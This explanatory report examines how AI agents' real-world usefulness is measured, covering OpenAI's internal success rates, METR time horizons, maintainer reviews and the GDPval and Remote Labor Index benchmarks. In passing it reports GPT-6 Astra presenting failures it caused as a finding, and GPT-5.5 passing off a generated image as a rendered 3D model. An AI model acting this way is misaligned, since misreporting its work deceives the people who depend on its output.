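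The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

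Epoch AI also removed a task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks once models master them keeps the trial difficult, but the average then leaves out work the models can already do. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, the leaders' average would have been about 68%.

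Eleven tasks are too few to rank models with similar scores. If a model's scores typically vary by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of its average is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The tie between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't contradict the Epoch index, which puts Astra ahead. The finding that no model was good enough is better supported, although it applies to one research organisation with its own standards.

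### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies that develop models can also measure how well agents do work that their own staff need done. In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often the coding agents its researchers use completed delegated tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

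The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. An average across both kinds of work would mislead a team that does only one of them.

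An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), described how the company estimates success. An AI agent went through records of researchers' sessions and classified the outcome of each task. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and sorted the rest by how long a person would probably need to complete them. It used an updated method for the November figures.

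Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly change a success rate. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome, and agents succeed on 32 of the other 70. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Tasks with clear outcomes may also be easier for agents, because agents can check their work against those outcomes.

According to the September report, researchers had also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. So when OpenAI said that month that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, it meant an intern working under human direction.

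### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better models. The success rates for monitoring and serving tasks, 79% and 25%, show how large this effect could be. If those rates stayed constant, a team that delegated only serving tasks in March and a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% serving tasks by October would see its success rate rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

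A shift that large is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and researchers may instead have been shifting toward harder tasks. People tend to give agents harder work as they come to trust them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If researchers inside OpenAI also moved on to harder tasks, the published rates understate how much the agents improved.

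Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could remove more of it by running each new model on the same sample of old requests, although that sample would slowly become less like the work researchers currently need.

Researchers at OpenAI find the agents useful despite their failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to have frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and the people interviewed also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

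### Naam's comparison with time horizons

For the same models, the 80% time horizons projected from Epoch index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that such figures show that benchmarks are badly misleading about real work.

Naam also puts the 26.7-hour horizon projected for the best model on 1 September at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. A ratio of 33 then corresponds to a projected horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's own model.

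OpenAI's published success rates are consistent with a figure that low. The table below shows METR's logistic curve fitted to the two groups of tasks, using lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their time ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
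| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied, but the same data can show fast growth in the 50% horizon.

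The 80% figures are also less certain, because both lie far below the shortest task in the calculation, and a curve through two points is weak evidence about 15-minute tasks. The 50% horizon for October is a better basis for comparison because it lies within the range of the data. METR's 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so a projected 80% horizon of 6.6 hours suggests a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours. That is about 12 to 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the 33-fold gap between the 80% horizons.

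### Three objections to the comparison

Naam considers three objections. The first is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. The projections assume that horizons still double with roughly every five points on the index, as they did before. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points, which is more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An error of a few points in a model's score can't account for that.

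The gap is also large for a horizon that METR measured directly. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was about 11.3 hours at 50%, although METR didn't consider it robust. That estimate suggests a horizon of two to three hours at 80%, which is roughly 10 to 14 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. OpenAI's researchers were probably using newer models by October, which would make the gap larger.

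Another objection is that Anthropic's models may be so far ahead that figures from OpenAI and Google are a poor guide to the best systems. Such a lead could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model anywhere with two companies' internal results, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's model with itself.

Anthropic hasn't published the data needed for the same calculation. It reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because the figure is a share of all that work, nobody can convert it into a success rate on delegated tasks.

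The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Benchmark makers try to remove tasks that nobody could do, but in real work a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is actually a hardware fault, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If one request in five were impossible, even an agent that completed all the others would succeed only 80% of the time, just enough to have an 80% horizon.

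Based on the fitted curve, if 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible at every length, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes, which would reduce the gap from 33 times to about 12 times. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap, but they would have to be very common to account for all of it.

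METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR times contractors who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who knows the code, the same task would count as several hours at METR and perhaps one hour at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also requires success without human help, so it may be too low if researchers sometimes step in when an agent would have finished anyway.

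The ratio of 33 is not a reliable measure of how far benchmarks overstate ability, because part of it comes from the choice of 80%, part probably comes from impossible tasks, and part may come from the definition of an hour. But none of these seems large enough to remove the gap, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. The projected horizon of 6.6 hours was much longer than the ordinary research tasks that one could safely delegate.

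### Passing a check and producing usable work

Part of the gap between test scores and results in real work comes from what testers count as success. A coding benchmark usually counts a solution as right if it passes a set of tests. A company that has to maintain the code also cares whether other people can understand it, whether it fits with the rest of the program, and whether it comes with its own tests.

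In August 2025, METR compared test results with human review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects, and 38% of its solutions passed the maintainers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed solutions as a maintainer would and found none ready to merge into the projects. The solutions often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or had untidy code.

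The solutions that passed were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to make one ready to use, about a third of the time the whole task would take. If an agent saves two thirds of the work on 38% of tasks, it saves about 25% of the work overall, minus the time people spend reviewing everything it produces. The agent's success rate would be 38% under automatic scoring and zero under holistic scoring, and neither number is a good measure of its value.

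In a later study, METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge changes written by AI agents. After adjusting for how often maintainers also reject changes written by people, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so some of the rejected changes might have needed only another round of work.

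A stricter standard has an especially large effect on 80% horizons. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 95% of very short tasks, and maintainers accept half of what passes. The agent then succeeds on only 47.5% of those tasks by the maintainers' standard, so it has no 80% horizon. If maintainers reject the same share at every length, the success rate still falls with task length, but the researchers would need a lower threshold to see the trend.

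These two studies used older models, and newer ones probably write better code. But the difference between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer also matters in training. Developers can automatically reward a model for passing tests, whereas maintainers' opinions are slow and expensive to collect. Test scores can therefore improve faster than the quality of the work.

### METR's judgement tasks

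In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of research that are hard to check, such as deciding which experiment is worth running or whether an argument is sound.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

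Those two findings can both be true if a competent design isn't always worth using. A new evaluation is useful to METR only if it is affordable and measures something that METR's existing tests miss. Someone who has worked there for a year knows what the organisation lacks, but a model with a written task description may lack that knowledge. METR's result therefore doesn't show whether the models lack judgement in general or lacked the knowledge that its staff use to judge designs.

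Trends on such tasks are hard to establish, and METR's Matt Putz expects them to remain so. Each result requires an expert's time, and experts may disagree. Small samples make this worse. If experts judged 20 designs and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A later model with a true rate of 14% might look like a breakthrough or like no progress, depending on luck.

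It is also impossible to say whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" is large or small compared with a doubling of the time horizon. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study of reliability, welcomed the creative tasks but said that a full understanding would take much more work.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Other benchmarks try to cover much more of the economy than just AI research. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reported that in February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval but 4% on the Remote Labor Index, two of the best-known benchmarks of this kind.

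| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks devised by experts | 240 past projects by paid freelancers |
| Main kinds of work | research and writing in 44 occupations | design, video, 3D models, architecture, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | experts compare the result with a professional's | people compare the result with a professional's |
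| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. People in these occupations do much of their work on a computer. Experts devised 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment, and in another, a supervisor at a detective agency writes up an insurance case. Expert graders compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the one they prefer, or call it a tie. They preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in another 14%.

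The projects in the Remote Labor Index come from freelancers on the website Upwork, who supplied the client's instructions, the files and their finished work. The clients had paid an average of about $600 per project. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, calls for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations. Another calls for arranging a song for particular instruments. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

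The best score on the index was 2.5% at its release. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted its evaluation. If the 15.8% covers all 240 projects, evaluators accepted Fable 5's work on 38 of them.

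HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* quotes Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on the benchmark, as saying that she did not expect a rapid jump. The best score was 4.17% at the time, and it then nearly quadrupled.

The testers also gave the newer models better conditions. Each could work for up to 24 hours in a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A separate agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because it costs more to run, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had $50. Some of the gain over earlier models therefore came from the setup, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had similar help and scored at most about half as high as Fable 5.

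### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two benchmarks' grading methods are too similar to explain a 70-point difference. Both compare the model's work with a professional's and count work that is as good as the professional's. But Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how evaluators make these comparisons, especially whether they judge as a paying customer would or go by appearances.

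Untidy working conditions can't explain the difference either, because both benchmarks provide nearly everything the model needs in the instructions and files. The third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, APEX-Agents, fills the workspace with irrelevant files. Its best score in February was 30%, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. But its makers also revised tasks to make them harder for models, so the irrelevant files may not explain the low score.

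Project length probably doesn't explain why models do worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, even though the Index's projects take people about four times as long. When the Center for AI Safety compared success rates on shorter and longer projects in the Index, models did no worse on the longer ones, and if anything slightly better. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a professional but too hard for a model, while a model can finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, so it doesn't work on this benchmark.

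The main reason is probably the kind of output required. GDPval mostly requires text, spreadsheets and slides. Models have trained on enormous numbers of these and can produce them by writing code. Many of the freelance projects require a model to operate design software and judge the result by eye or ear. In one, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom. It also delivered an attractive picture, which might have satisfied a client who opened nothing else, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering the 3D model.

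A deliverable with many parts is also harder to get entirely right. Sehwag says that agents often complete parts of a project but struggle to put everything together. If a client would reject a project when any of ten parts is wrong, an agent that gets each part right 97% of the time succeeds on 74% of projects, while one that gets each part right 83% of the time succeeds on 16%. Those success rates are close to the best scores on the two benchmarks. The real projects don't divide so neatly, but a moderate difference in the quality of the parts could produce a very large difference in the share of acceptable projects.

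Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for the freelance projects. It set the judge's threshold using older models, for which the judge and the human evaluators both gave an average of about 3%. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

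The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it found a nearly sixfold improvement from the older models to Opus 4.8, while people found about a 2.5-fold improvement. To notice the fake picture of the bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which requires the same skill the model being judged lacked.

The same problem could affect OpenAI's internal figures, because an AI agent also classified those outcomes. If newer models produce work that looks finished but has subtler faults, the classifier may miss more faults each month, and the success rate will seem to rise faster than it does. The outcomes of OpenAI's tasks are easier to check than a bathroom design, so the error may be much smaller.

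Neither benchmark tests a whole job. The model gets one set of instructions and returns one set of files, without asking questions or getting feedback from the client. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models with higher scores to be more useful assistants, and people's work to shift towards delegating and checking as scores rise. They don't think even a perfect score would mean AI could replace the people in those occupations.

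The average also depends on which occupations the makers include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of a leading model. Their own benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields in which they think such models are most valuable, including chip design, biology and law. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but the score would be of little help to an estate agent or a government office deciding whether to buy one, because GDPx deliberately leaves out both kinds of work.
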